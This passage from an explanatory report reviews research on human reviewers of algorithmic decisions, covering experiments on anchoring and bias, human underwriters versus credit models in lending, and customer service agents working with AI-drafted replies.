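The effects on discrimination were mixed. Without AI, the professionals as a whole tended to favour women, although the bankers among them showed no preference by gender, nationality or age. The preference for women disappeared with the fair AI and shrank with the generic AI. Among male professionals, however, the generic AI replaced a preference for women with a preference for men. The report's summary says that the generic AI introduced a bias against women, but its detailed results describe less gender discrimination overall.

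The result for nationality is clearer. With the generic AI, the professionals chose Italians less often, and the change was larger among Italian professionals than German ones. The fair AI did not remove the German professionals' preference for Germans, even though it ignored nationality.

Gaudeul and colleagues also tested whether good advice could help people discriminate more precisely. Suppose an employer will hire a woman only if she scores at least two points higher than the man, and the woman's true score is 7 and the man's is 6. If advice gives him the exact scores, he hires the man. Without it, he might misjudge the scores as 8 and 5 and hire the woman. The experiment did not support this idea. Professionals who said they preferred one gender or nationality chose more of those applicants, but having an AI did not make this tendency consistently stronger or weaker.

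The professionals had little insight into their own behaviour. Those who said they relied on the AI were no more likely to follow it than the others. People who used the generic AI rated its fairness as highly as others rated that of the fair AI. A bank should therefore not use a staff survey to find out whether its officers follow a model too readily.

### Showing admissions officers different scores

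Deliberately giving real applicants worse scores as an experiment would be unethical. Lee and colleagues avoided this in a study at a selective American university during its 2022 admissions cycle. They built two models that predicted, with about equal accuracy, how likely the university was to admit each applicant. One was trained on a single year of past decisions and the other on two.

Both models scored applicants from 1 to 10, and they gave different scores to 73% of the 19,545 applicants. For each application, the researchers chose at random which model's score the admissions officers would see, so when the scores differed, chance decided whether the officers saw the more favourable one. The officers did not know which model had produced the score they saw.

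The university admitted about 4.4% of applicants when officers saw the more favourable score, and about 4.0% when they saw the less favourable one. The difference of 0.42 percentage points could easily be due to chance. It did not grow steadily as the models disagreed more, although it should have if officers were relying heavily on the score. Applications had risen and the officers were short of time, so this result counts against the idea that busy professionals automatically follow whatever number they see.

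However, the experiment could not detect small effects. The data are compatible with an increase in the admission rate of up to about one percentage point. Because only 4% of applicants are admitted, a one-point increase would mean a quarter more admissions, which would matter to applicants.

The null result also does not show that officers corrected the models' mistakes. Admissions decisions have no agreed right answer, so nobody can calculate *h* or *f*. The officers may have ignored the scores, or given them real weight but treated a 6 and a 7 as much the same. Lee and colleagues say their design cannot distinguish between the two.

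It also does not show what would have happened without a score, because every officer saw one. Lee and colleagues point out that applicants with higher scores were admitted more often, and take this as evidence that the scores mattered. But the models had learned to predict the university's decisions, so the same pattern would have appeared if nobody had looked at the scores.

The way the university used the scores may explain the result. It presented them as a rough guide to which applications deserved attention, set no cut-off, and also gave officers essays and recommendation letters to read. A bank might get very different results if its screen shows "refuse" and officers must justify any other decision. The experiment also compared two models built in nearly the same way and did not test whether either was fair.

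### From the early experiments to the 2026 evidence

For *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (2019), Green and Chen asked people recruited online to predict whether borrowers would repay loans and whether defendants would break the terms of their release. The participants were not loan officers and could not question the borrowers. They saw an algorithm's risk estimate in several formats, some of which improved their predictions, but in every format they failed to judge how accurate they or the algorithm were. They did not rely on the algorithm more when it performed better, and they responded to its advice in biased ways.

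A year later, De-Arteaga and colleagues found more encouraging evidence among professionals who answered calls to a child welfare hotline and decided which reports to investigate. As Lee and colleagues recount, staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the risk score on their screen was wrong, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. Good reviewers override wrong answers more often than right ones, as these staff did. The staff had also heard the caller describe the family's situation, which may have helped them notice when a score made no sense.

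Professionals with the authority to override an algorithm have narrowed racial gaps in some cases and widened them in others. Lee and colleagues describe a 2022 study by Cheng and colleagues of call screeners in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. The algorithm alone would have produced a gap of 20% between the rates at which Black and white children's cases went forward, and the screeners reduced it to 9%. In Kentucky, a study by Albright found that judges who departed from a recommended default for bail were more likely to set harsher conditions for Black defendants than for comparable white ones.

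Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled the results of 106 experiments. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better. In one experiment on detecting fake reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time and people with AI 69%, according to *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026). Clark (2024), in *When Combinations of Humans and A.I. are Useful*, gives the AI's own accuracy as 73%. For every 100 reviews, people therefore overruled the AI wrongly four more times than they overruled it rightly.

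*Confirmation bias* (2025) explains that in the 2024 analysis, combinations of people and AI typically did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better than the people, but did better than either alone when the people were better. They also tended to lose performance on decisions and gain it when creating content. In the studies from 2022 and 2023, the analysis found no overall gain or loss compared with the better of the two, which left open whether newer systems were solving the problem.

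The latest evidence suggests that they were not. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers, all of them about generative AI. They measured the differences in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely results vary:

| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People with AI, compared with people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
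| People with AI, compared with the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

The top row suggests that if a bank's officers already decide every application, giving them a model will usually help. A bank that already has an accurate automatic system has reason to be cautious about adding officers, as the bottom row suggests.

The bottom row is less certain. Only 171 of the 1,955 results in the 2026 analysis came from experiments that also tested the AI alone, and individual results varied widely. The AI agents may have misread some papers, and the researchers checked only small samples by hand. Online crowdworkers also benefited less from AI than other participants, so experiments that rely on them may underestimate what trained professionals can do. But the same pattern appeared in two sets of studies that barely overlap, so it is hard to dismiss as a feature of older AI.

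### Green's case against relying on oversight rules

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies and argued that they assume people can oversee algorithms in ways the evidence suggests they cannot. If so, requiring oversight wastes reviewers' time and also helps government agencies keep using faulty algorithms without fixing them, because an agency can answer criticism by pointing out that a person makes the final decision.

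The reviewer is also convenient to blame. Suppose a bank's model wrongly refuses many self-employed applicants, and an officer signs the refusals. When one applicant complains, the bank can say the officer should have noticed, and the developer can say the model only gave advice. The officer didn't choose the model or how many files she had to review, but only her name is on the decision.

Green wanted agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, produce evidence that the proposed oversight works, and get democratic approval before they start. He did not propose removing people from decisions. Democratic approval would suit a state exam board better than a private bank, but a financial regulator could still ask the bank for evidence that its oversight works.

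A defender of oversight rules can reply that Green's evidence comes mostly from people in poor conditions for review. The child welfare staff who resisted wrong scores and the call screeners who narrowed a racial gap were professionals with information of their own. If reviewers fail when they have two minutes and the same facts as the model, the remedy is to require better conditions, which the legal test of meaningful involvement is already meant to do. Dropping the requirement for human review would leave applicants with the model's errors and nobody who could hear their side. A reviewer can also explain her decision and listen, which has value even if the error rate stays the same.

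This is a good argument for keeping a human reviewer, but it does not justify a rule that only requires one. The Kentucky judges were also professionals with information and authority, and they widened a gap. Nobody can tell from a job description whether a bank's officers will act more like the judges or the call screeners. Green's demand for evidence therefore still holds, and so does his point about blame. A law can address both by holding the bank responsible for the final decisions, whoever signed them, and by requiring it to measure how review changes them.

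### What helps reviewers

**Judging before seeing the score** prevents anchoring on it. The officer records her own decision first, and a colleague settles any disagreement with the system. Suppose the system is wrong 5% of the time, the officer is wrong 10% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. They disagree on 14% of cases and are both wrong on 0.5%. If the colleague settles 90% of disagreements correctly, the final error rate is 1.9%.

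Disputed cases tend to be hard, so the colleague may be right about only 70% of them. The error rate would then be 4.7%, barely better than the system alone, even though a person has read every file. The benefit is smaller still if the officer and the system make the same mistakes. In one version of Green and Chen's experiment, participants made their own prediction, saw the algorithm's and could then revise theirs, but they still failed to judge how accurate the algorithm was.

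**Explanations** have a disappointing record in experiments, although recent results are better. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work by Bansal and colleagues in which people accepted advice more readily when it came with an explanation, but were no more accurate. This is dangerous for review because an explanation that makes a wrong answer more persuasive lowers *h*. In the Joint Research Centre experiment, everyone with an AI saw explanations, and those who could see that the generic AI marked people down for their nationality still chose fewer Italians.

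By contrast, the 2026 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues found that people gained more from AI when it explained its answers. The analysis measured this gain against people working alone, so it does not show that people caught more of the AI's errors. The researchers also warn that studies with explanations may differ from the others in ways that account for the result.

Daish and colleagues tried a different kind of explanation that warned people about possible ethnic bias in the AI. They asked 48 non-experts to make parole decisions alone, with AI recommendations, and with recommendations plus the warnings. With the warnings, people showed less ethnic and sex bias than when they decided alone, but their decisions were only marginally fairer than with the plain recommendations.

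Most of the improvement may therefore have come from the recommendations, which the researchers balanced between groups. They also generated the bias levels in the warnings at random, so participants could not have used them to tell which recommendations came from a biased model. The warnings may simply have reminded people to be careful. A lender would need to test the warnings with a real model and real loan officers.

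**Training** is often recommended, but little direct evidence supports it. Telling people about a system's bias is not enough, since the professionals in the Joint Research Centre experiment knew which AI they had and the generic one still influenced them. More than half of them often used decision support systems at work, so experience did not solve the problem either. In a University of Washington hiring experiment, bias fell by 13% when participants first took a test designed to detect unconscious bias, according to HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*. That drop is modest and was measured in the same session, so it does not show how officers would behave a month later.

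Interviewees in the Joint Research Centre study wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI. Specific guidance could help. An instruction such as "approve if a new payslip brings the debt below the limit" gives a loan officer a reason to override and something to check, while "use your judgement" gives neither. Gaudeul and colleagues also recommend showing reviewers data on their own performance and biases. Examiners can learn from essays that senior colleagues have marked, but loan officers get no such feedback on their refusals.

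Reviewers need time for checks that involve getting new information. An agent with an extra ten minutes can ask the courier for a photograph of a parcel, but the extra time does little for a loan officer who can only reread the same six facts. None of these studies varied reviewing time alone, so they don't show how many minutes a loan application needs.

A reviewer with the authority to override the system can correct its errors, but can also add new ones. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre experiment were free to reject the AI's advice and often did, but gained nothing from doing so. The child welfare staff had less freedom, because a supervisor had to approve their overrides, but they still resisted wrong scores. Having a supervisor review overrides may even lower *f*, provided that the supervisor does not treat every request as a nuisance. To avoid encouraging officers to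 accept the model's answer automatically, a bank could also ask them to justify a sample of the decisions in which they followed it.

Dividing the work looks more promising than asking a person to repeat the system's job. Vaccaro and colleagues found in 2026 that people and AI did better together when they handled different parts of a task, whether compared with people alone or with the better of the two. This evidence is also exploratory, but it fits what reviewers are good at. A bank could ask a loan officer to confirm an applicant's income and find out why he missed two payments last spring, instead of asking whether she agrees with a predicted default risk of 12%. The model could then recalculate the risk using facts it didn't have before.

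## Human underwriters and credit models

Lending is a good place to test whether human reviewers improve decisions, because borrowers eventually repay or default. However, lenders see these outcomes only for the loans they approve (the "selective labels" problem), and repayment alone cannot show whether the decisions were fair. Several recent studies have used real loans to compare underwriters with models.

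### What happens to a referred application

Khoei (2025), in *When Models Fail*, describes how lenders decide on American car loans. The buyer usually applies through the dealer, who can send the application to several lenders. Each lender's software assesses the applicant's credit score, income and debts, and the size of the loan relative to the car's value. It then approves the application, rejects it or refers it to an underwriter. It refers applications that fall outside the limits for automatic approval, and those with missing or contradictory data, such as an address that doesn't match the Social Security number.

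The underwriter sees the application, the credit report, the main debt and payment ratios, and any history the applicant has with the lender. She doesn't see all the factors behind the algorithm's recommendation. Not seeing them may help her form her own view, but she can't tell how heavily the model has already counted an old bankruptcy, so she may penalise the applicant for it twice.

The underwriter can ask the dealer to clear up contradictions, and request documents if the stated income looks too high for the applicant's job. She can also check whether the applicant's finances have recovered since a bankruptcy, which stays on a credit report for seven to ten years. She then approves the loan, refuses it, or approves it on conditions, such as a larger deposit, a cheaper car or a second person who shares the debt.

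An underwriter can override a credit score by approving an applicant who scored below the cutoff (a low-side override) or refusing one who scored above it (a high-side override). Only low-side overrides lead to loans, so a lender can find out whether its underwriters are too generous but not whether they refuse good borrowers.

To learn from overrides, a lender has to record the model's recommendation, the final decision, the reason for any difference and any new facts. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) studies a Chinese small-business lender that requires its officers to write down their reasons and what they learned from the applicant. But data protection rules bar the company from keeping rejected applications, so nobody can later examine whom it turned away.

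### When an applicant doesn't fit the form

Züger and colleagues at the Alexander von Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society (HIIG) in Berlin studied how German banks handle consumer loans of up to about €1 million. They interviewed 19 experts, ten of whom worked for lenders. The banks' systems combine an outside credit score with an internal rating based on data such as account transactions. They then show a green light for approval, red for refusal or yellow for an unclear case. A yellow light sends the application to a risk analyst, who can consider other criteria and decide largely independently of the system.

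Front-desk staff help applicants enter their details correctly and pass unclear cases to analysts. When the data are clear, front-desk staff have no authority over the decision, according to HIIG's *The Human in the Loop in automated credit lending* (2025). A refusal is therefore no less automated when an employee can only pass it on. Analysts have more freedom. A credit risk expert told Züger and colleagues that an analyst may approve a loan despite a poor rating or refuse one despite a good one.

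Some applicants get the wrong result because the form has no place for their circumstances. One adviser described a man who had accepted a severance payment shortly before retirement. His pension would start in ten months, and the payment easily covered his expenses until then, but the system treated him as having no income. In another case, a bank manually processed a home loan for parents on parental leave.

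Züger and colleagues call this "special case handling" and propose adding it to the list of roles people play in automated decisions. It differs from correcting the model's prediction because the employee has to notice that the model is using the wrong description of the applicant. A yellow light won't always identify these cases, because the system's confidence may be high when it recommends refusing a loan to a man without an income.

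Someone who applies online may have no free-text box to explain any of this, while an applicant at a branch can tell an employee about the pension. Two people with the same finances may therefore get different decisions.

Experience can also lead to bad refusals. One adviser complained that colleagues turn down sound customers because the bank once had a default in the same industry. The interviews show that such cases occur but not how often, and many interviewees were describing the value of their own profession. The systems used rules rather than machine learning, although some front-desk staff called them AI. A model trained on account transactions might recognise a severance payment, but it would still need enough past examples to learn what such a payment means.

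### Where automated underwriting does better

*Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025) compared human underwriting with full automation in a randomised experiment on car loans. Automated underwriting produced 10.2% higher profits and 6.8% lower default rates, or about 93 defaults for every 100 under human underwriting.

In the published version of Jansen, Nguyen and Shams's paper, people and the algorithm performed about equally well on simple, low-risk loans. People did much worse as loans became riskier or more complex, while the algorithm's performance stayed fairly stable. An early version (2020) had considered whether people would do better with applicants who have low incomes and thin credit files, because people can consider more nuanced information, but the published results suggest the opposite for risky loans in general.

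Chen and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Liu that helps explain this. At a small-business lender in China, loan officers used fewer pieces of data than a machine learning model, combined them in simpler ways and paid more attention to the most striking ones. An officer assessing someone with three loans, an irregular income and a recent missed payment has to weigh many numbers against each other, and a model is usually better at that.

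Car lenders compete for the same borrower, which gives an underwriter a reason to offer too low a rate to win the loan. *Rise of the Machines* found a larger gap between people and the algorithm where such conflicts of interest were more likely, so a lender might gain part of the benefit of automation by changing how it rewards its underwriters. The experiment tested people against the algorithm, so it doesn't show how well underwriters would do with the algorithm's advice.

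### Officers who can change the model's terms

At the lender that Chen and colleagues studied, loan officers made the decisions from 2016 to 2020, and an AI system made them alone from 2021 to mid-2023. The company then brought officers back to decide with the AI's advice. Regulators had capped its interest rates at 24%, which made it harder to cover high risks with high rates, and competition was pushing it to lend to a broader range of small businesses.

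The AI uses more than 20,000 variables to recommend whether to approve a loan, how much to lend, at what rate and for how long. The company randomly assigns each application to an officer, who talks online for about half an hour with the applicant and the employee who took the application. The officer then makes the final decision on all four points.

Chen and colleagues analysed 18,490 loans that 24 officers approved in 2024. The AI had recommended refusing 61% of these loans. On average, the officers approved 161,846 yuan at 14.5% interest, while the AI had recommended 126,947 yuan at 18.2%. The officers also gave borrowers about eight months longer to repay than the AI had recommended.

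Before paying the officers, the company earned an average of 13,153 yuan per loan, about 9% more than the estimated 12,109 on the AI's terms. The gain averaged only 0.2% of the amount borrowed, and the officers' changes reduced the profit on about 43% of loans.

The estimate of what the AI's terms would have earned depends on how much borrowers would have taken with a different credit limit. In an example from the paper, the AI recommended a limit of 100,000 yuan at 15.8%, and the officer approved 200,000 at 13.8%. The borrower took 100,000, which earned the company 5,933. Chen and colleagues assume that he would have borrowed half as much with half the limit, so they estimate that the AI's terms would have earned 3,491 on a loan of 50,000. But the AI's limit allowed him to borrow the full 100,000. If he had, its terms would have earned 6,982, and the officer's decision would have cost the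 company about 1,050 instead of gaining it 2,442.

The researchers defend their assumption by showing that people with higher limits borrow more. This may be partly because officers give higher limits to people who say they need more money. When the researchers assumed instead that borrowers would borrow the same amount whenever the AI's limit allowed it, their results on what makes officers useful were much weaker.

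For loans that the AI would have refused, the researchers assume that the company would have lent the money to other people at the previous month's average rate, but they keep the actual borrower's repayment record. The comparison therefore also can't show whether the officers picked out reliable borrowers whom the AI would have refused, and finding such borrowers is the main reason to let people override refusals.

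Comparing the officers' results across types of loan is more informative. The table shows the study's estimates, converted to yuan per 100,000 borrowed. On the same basis, the officers' average contribution was about 210 yuan.

| Circumstances of the loan | Difference in the officer's contribution |
| --- | --- |
| Officer's notes mention support from the borrower's family | +460 |
| Notes explain a lawsuit or unusual cash flow | +440 |
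| Notes are among the longest quarter | +370 |
| Notes discuss the prospects of the business | +220 |
| A client or acquaintance recommended the borrower | +220 |
| Officer approved the loan in a peak hour | −230 |
| Officer approved it just before or after a holiday | −380 |
| Officer asked for documents the AI had already processed | −480 |
| The employee who took the application worked in a remote area | −600 |
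| Officer was behind colleagues in the number of approvals | −700 |
| Officer and borrower came from the same province | −1,000 |
| Borrower had loans from other lenders | −1,470 |

The upper rows mostly involve soft information, meaning facts and impressions that are hard to put into a standard form. For example, one officer noted that a borrower's debts had risen because he had renovated his home, and that the work was now finished. The model's data included the debts but not the reason for them.

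The lower rows of the table involve favouritism, pressure, tiredness and poor use of the AI's advice. The largest loss was on borrowers with several loans, which fits Jansen and colleagues' finding that people do worse on complex cases. Chen and colleagues interpret this loss, and the loss on loans where officers requested documents again, as signs that officers distrusted the algorithm. That is plausible, since one officer told the researchers that his ten years' experience gave him better judgement than the model. But an officer may also ask for a bank statement because something in the interview didn't make sense.

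Until July 2024, the company did not explicitly consider loan quality when it assessed its officers. It then began giving equal weight to the number of loans they approved and the default rate on their loans from the previous 12 months. After the change, information about family support and business prospects added more to profits, and ties to a borrower's home province did less harm. However, officers who were behind their colleagues did worse than before, and the losses associated with distrust of the AI grew. The company also separated its lending and sales departments around the same time, so the new assessment may not explain all of these changes.

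An earlier field experiment by Costello, Down and Mehta (2020) directly compared lenders working under different rules. It studied trade credit, in which suppliers let customers pay later. All the lenders saw an automated system's recommendations, but half had more freedom to depart from them. According to Chen and colleagues, those with more freedom reduced credit risk further, especially for private clients without social media accounts. Public information about such clients is likely to be scarce, so a person who knows them has more to add.

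### Checking borrowers at LendingClub

In *Second Opinions*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML, Woo, Kim and Ryu (2026) examined whether people can spot risks that an algorithm misses. They used LendingClub data from 2007 to 2020, when the company had people verify some borrowers' details after an algorithm had assessed the borrowers. Among borrowers with identical credit profiles, those who were verified paid significantly higher interest rates than those who were not. The extra interest helped predict who would default, even after accounting for the algorithm's rate.

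Woo and colleagues describe the choice of borrowers for verification as random. If it was, borrowers with hidden problems should be equally common in both groups, and the difference in rates must come from the verification. But they write that LendingClub "also" chose some borrowers at random, in addition to those who needed review. Matching borrowers on their credit profiles can't fully separate the two kinds. If a fraud filter selected someone because her stated employer seemed not to exist, and the data don't include that warning, she might pay more and default more often than her matched counterpart. In that case, the filter would have detected the risk, not the verification.

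Borrowers could also drop out. Harvard's account of a 2010 case study reports that half of LendingClub's pre-approved borrowers who needed verification did not complete it, because they failed to respond or sent too little information. If those with something to hide gave up, the remaining borrowers would be safer than average. But people with a cheaper offer elsewhere might also not bother to send their payslips, which would leave riskier borrowers behind. That second effect could produce more defaults among verified borrowers even if the reviewers had no special skill.

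Another objection is that higher rates may themselves cause defaults. On a three-year loan of $10,000, raising the rate from 12% to 15% adds about $15 to the monthly payment. Most borrowers can afford that, but some who are already struggling cannot. A reviewer who raised rates at random could then seem to have predicted defaults that she helped cause.

To answer this, Woo and colleagues used a shock to LendingClub's funding in 2016. If the shock changed interest rates for reasons unrelated to individual borrowers, any resulting change in defaults would be due to the rates themselves. They concluded that the reviewers' adjustments mainly reflected existing risk. The approach is sensible, but it works only if the shock affected defaults solely through interest rates. A funding crisis could also have changed who applied to LendingClub or whom it accepted. Nor does the method resolve the objection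 about how the company chose borrowers for verification, because hidden differences between those chosen and the rest would also count as existing risk.

Woo and colleagues think that reviewers interpreted the same information differently from the algorithm. Harvard's account suggests a simpler explanation. LendingClub's staff called employers' HR departments to confirm that borrowers worked there, which gave them information that an unverified application lacks.

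The researchers also suggest that reviewers raised rates partly out of caution, because charging too little might look worse for them than charging too much. Verified borrowers would then pay more than the risk the reviewers found would justify, even if the adjustments made default predictions more accurate.

### When the past is a poor guide

The pandemic changed jobs and incomes in ways that were not reflected in the earlier loans used to train credit models. *Models behaving badly*, in the Review of Finance, describes the problem this caused for online business lenders in March 2020. These lenders relied on statistical models and data such as credit scores and bank statements, while traditional lenders often also used what they had learned about customers over time. Khoei cites the same research as showing that the models became unreliable and that the online lenders cut back or stopped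 lending.

Khoei tested whether human underwriters coped better, using American car loans made from 2018 to 2022. Lenders differ widely in how much they automate. Capital One and Ford Credit rely almost entirely on automated underwriting, while people still underwrite more than half of Nissan's loans. Comparing a lender's automated loans with its manual ones would be misleading, because lenders tend to send riskier applicants to people.

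Khoei therefore looked for credit scores at which a lender's use of automation jumped. At Nissan, borrowers with scores just above 720 were 16 percentage points more likely to get an automated decision than those just below. Volkswagen had jumps of 20 percentage points at a score of 660 and 24 at 700. Borrowers on either side of these cut-offs were otherwise much alike, so a difference in their default rates would probably come from how the lender assessed them.

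Before the pandemic, automated and manual loans near the cut-offs performed about equally well. Afterwards, automated loans did worse. Khoei also compared fully automated lenders with lenders that used both methods, and again found that automation did worse after the pandemic began:

| | Within 12 months | Within 24 months | Within 36 months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average default rate near the cut-offs | 0.3% | 1.4% | 2.7% |
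| Extra defaults on automated loans | 3.6 points | 9.1 points | 14.3 points |
| Average default rate in the wider sample | 1.2% | 2.9% | 4.7% |
| Extra defaults at fully automated lenders | 1.2 points | 1.9 points | 2.6 points |

The estimates near the cut-offs are very large. If automation added 14.3 percentage points to the default rate, at least about 14% of the affected loans must have defaulted, compared with an average of 2.7%. This is possible because the estimate applies only to borrowers whose assessment changed from manual to automated at a cut-off. But the estimate is calculated by dividing one small number by another. Khoei's figures imply that the default rate just above the cut-offs rose by only about 0.8 points relative to the rate just below, and the method attributes all of this rise to roughly 5.5% of borrowers. If lenders changed anything else at the same scores after the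 pandemic began, a small effect of that change on defaults would look about 18 times as large.

The comparison between lenders gives more believable numbers, but fully automated lenders may have differed from the others in ways that mattered during the pandemic. The two methods have different weaknesses and both suggest that automation did worse, so the evidence for this is fairly good, though how much worse is uncertain.

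Khoei's explanation is that underwriters became more cautious while the models stayed the same. Manual loans became smaller and shorter than automated ones, and covered a smaller share of the car's value. Underwriters may have realised that government support was temporarily inflating credit scores, or that people in certain industries were likely to lose their jobs, but the loan records don't include their reasoning. Interest rates on automated loans also rose relative to those on manual loans, and Khoei accepts that this may explain some of the extra defaults. Woo and colleagues had to address the same problem, although here the automated loans had the higher rates.

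Retraining a model requires new repayment records, which take months to arrive. But a manager can lower the largest loan the model can approve without retraining it. If simple caution explains most of the underwriters' advantage, a lender could get some of the benefit by tightening its automatic limits as soon as a crisis begins. Underwriters would still be better able to distinguish a restaurant worker who has just lost his job from one whose employer is doing well with deliveries.

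Lenders that used both methods shifted only a small share of their loans to underwriters, despite the underwriters' advantage. The automated share fell by 2.6 percentage points, and Khoei attributes the limited shift to the difficulty of finding and training more staff. Fully automated lenders had no underwriters to shift loans to. The gap in defaults later narrowed, probably because lenders updated their models with data from the pandemic.

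### What underwriters know and how consistently they use it

These studies support the idea that people contribute most when they have information the model lacks, such as when a pension will start or why a borrower's debts have risen.

They also suggest that lenders should be careful about referring "complex" cases to people. An application may be complex because it contains many figures that affect each other, or because an important fact is missing. Jansen and colleagues' results, and the losses on Chinese borrowers with several loans, suggest that a model should usually handle the first kind. An underwriter is more useful for the second, if she can find the missing fact.

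There is also fairly strong evidence that inconsistency cancels out some of this benefit. Officers added less value during busy hours, even though the hour of review doesn't change how risky a borrower's business is. They also did worse when they were behind their colleagues. These associations don't prove that tiredness or pressure caused the weaker performance, but the random assignment of applications makes it less likely that certain officers got harder cases.

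Some departures from a model follow a regular pattern, however. *Managers versus Machines* (2022) found that bank managers' final ratings of commercial loans differed substantially from the scorecard's, but that fairly simple machine learning models could reproduce the managers' choices with more than 95% accuracy. The managers relied mostly on financial figures, gave some weight to the quality of the borrower's management, and made up for the scorecard's failure to distinguish enough between industries.

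A bank could add such a pattern to its model, leaving managers more time for unusual cases. It would first have to check that the pattern predicts repayment, because the pattern may reflect prejudice, which the model would then reproduce. The study also found considerable "idiosyncratic discretion", which may have included both private knowledge and inconsistency.

Soft information can also become ordinary data once someone writes it down. Chen and colleagues had research assistants classify 2,000 of the officers' comments and trained a language model to classify the rest. The lender could use the same method to feed notes about family support or finished building work into its credit model. Officers would still have to ask the questions and judge whether the answers were believable, but the model could weigh more of the information.

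### Discretion and approval-rate gaps

An officer can raise profits without treating groups more equally. Chen and colleagues measured profit, Woo and colleagues measured interest rates and default prediction, and Khoei measured defaults and loan terms. None of the three compared outcomes by race, sex or nationality. Jansen and colleagues' main results concern profits and defaults, and Costello and colleagues' concern credit risk. The Joint Research Centre experiment did compare choices by gender and nationality, but the bankers in it lent points in a game.

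Records of approved loans aren't enough to show how discretion affects the gap in approval rates between groups, because calculating that gap also requires data on the people who were refused. Measuring the gap by race is especially difficult for car loans in the United States, where lenders generally may not ask applicants their race.

The most relevant field evidence is a 2024 study by Howell and colleagues, which Khoei cites as showing that automation reduces discrimination in lending. The study found that banks making the US government's pandemic loans to small businesses lent more to Black-owned firms after automating their processing. The banks bore no credit risk on these loans, so fear of default could not justify turning a firm away. This suggests that human discretion had widened the racial gap in lending, but automation also made small loans cheaper to process, which would have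 helped Black-owned firms even if no banker had been prejudiced. The result also may not apply to ordinary loans, where an underwriter can have good reasons to refuse.

Information that helps predict repayment can also widen a gap between groups. At the Chinese lender, clients or acquaintances had recommended 34% of the borrowers. Suppose officers approve 70% of borderline applicants with a recommendation and 50% of those without one. If 40% of Group A and 10% of Group B have a recommendation, the officers approve 58% of Group A and 52% of Group B. They apply the same rule to everyone but refuse people with fewer connections more often. The same could happen if officers favour applicants whose families can help them repay.

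The Chinese officers' ties to their home provinces are more worrying, because officers added less to profits on loans to people from their own province. Chen and colleagues had expected officers to be more lenient with these borrowers, for example by charging them less. If they were, the lender lost profit and borrowers from other provinces were treated worse.

Discretion could also narrow the gap in approvals between women and men. A system that treats parental leave as a permanent loss of income will refuse more women than men if women take more of the leave. A German bank that handles these cases manually may approve more women, if applicants reach someone with the authority to help. HIIG warns that staff prejudice can also work against applicants. It recommends extending Germany's anti-discrimination law to consumer credit and making unjustified refusals easier to challenge.

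A lender that keeps its refused applications can measure how its underwriters affect the gap in approval rates between groups by comparing the model's recommendation for each applicant with the underwriter's decision. If the model would approve 60% of men and 54% of women, and the underwriters approve 62% and 60%, they have reduced the gap from 6 percentage points to 2. The lender would still have to wait for repayments to find out whether the additional approvals were good decisions.

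## Human agents and AI in customer service

Customer service departments often find out within days whether a decision was right, because customers with an unsolved problem come back. Lenders can wait years to find out, so it is easier in customer service to test how people and AI should share the work, although repeat contacts don't reveal the problems of customers who give up.

### Three ways to share the work

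In the most cautious arrangement, the AI drafts a reply and a human agent sends it. The agent can stop a wrong statement or refund before it reaches the customer if they check the draft against the order and the company's policy.

Alternatively, the AI talks to customers directly and passes the cases it cannot settle to a human agent. The agent can fix the cases that reach her, but she cannot undo what the AI has already told the customer, and she never hears from customers who believed a wrong answer and left satisfied.

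The AI can also issue refunds, cancel orders or change account details, while a person approves anything above a limit. The limit prevents single large mistakes, but small ones can still add up. If the limit is €200 and a faulty rule pays out 3,000 refunds of €40, the shop loses €120,000 without an agent reviewing any of them. A cap on the daily total would stop the loss sooner.

A money limit is also useless for actions that have no price, such as resetting a password. The Instagram breach showed how much a wrong reset can harm the account's owner. Approval rules should therefore also depend on whether the company can undo the action. It can restore a cancelled subscription in a minute, but it cannot undo a thief's reading of someone's messages.

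### What agents do with drafts

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 agents, mostly in the Philippines, who gave technical support by chat to small American businesses. Their employer introduced an AI assistant mainly between autumn 2020 and early 2021. The assistant ran on GPT-3, a language model now several generations old, and its developers gave extra weight to the best agents' chats in training. Agents could send its suggestions, edit them or ignore them.

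The company could train only a few agents at a time, so members of the same team got the assistant in different months. The researchers compared agents who had it with those who did not yet have it or never got it. Managers chose who went first, which makes the comparison weaker than a randomised experiment, but a small randomised pilot gave similar results.

With the assistant, agents resolved 15% more issues an hour, or about 2.3 instead of 2.0. They finished chats faster and handled more of them at once, while the share of issues they resolved and their customers' satisfaction hardly changed. The least skilled fifth of agents resolved 36% more an hour. The most skilled fifth gained nothing, and their resolution rate and customer satisfaction fell slightly. Newcomers who had used the assistant for two months did as well as agents with more than six months' experience and no assistant.

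Brynjolfsson and colleagues think the AI assistant passed on the habits of the best agents. During software outages, agents who had used it for a few months still worked faster than before they got it, which suggests they had learned something. The outages were rare, so this estimate is rough.

Agents followed 38% of the AI's suggestions on average. This share grew over time, even among the most skilled agents, although the quality of their work had slipped. They may have started to accept adequate drafts when they could have written better replies.

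In *Generative AI in Action*, Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026) report a randomised trial of AI-drafted suggestions for customer service agents on Taobao, Alibaba's main shopping site. In January and February 2024, 2,895 of 5,940 fairly new agents were given an AI assistant that suggested a diagnosis of the customer's problem and a solution. They used it in 21.5% of their chats, usually without editing the text.

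Access to the assistant cut the time needed to identify the problem by about 8% and raised the average rating by 0.04 points on a five-point scale. The share of customers who came back with the same problem within three days stayed at 38%, so the assistant apparently did not help solve more problems.

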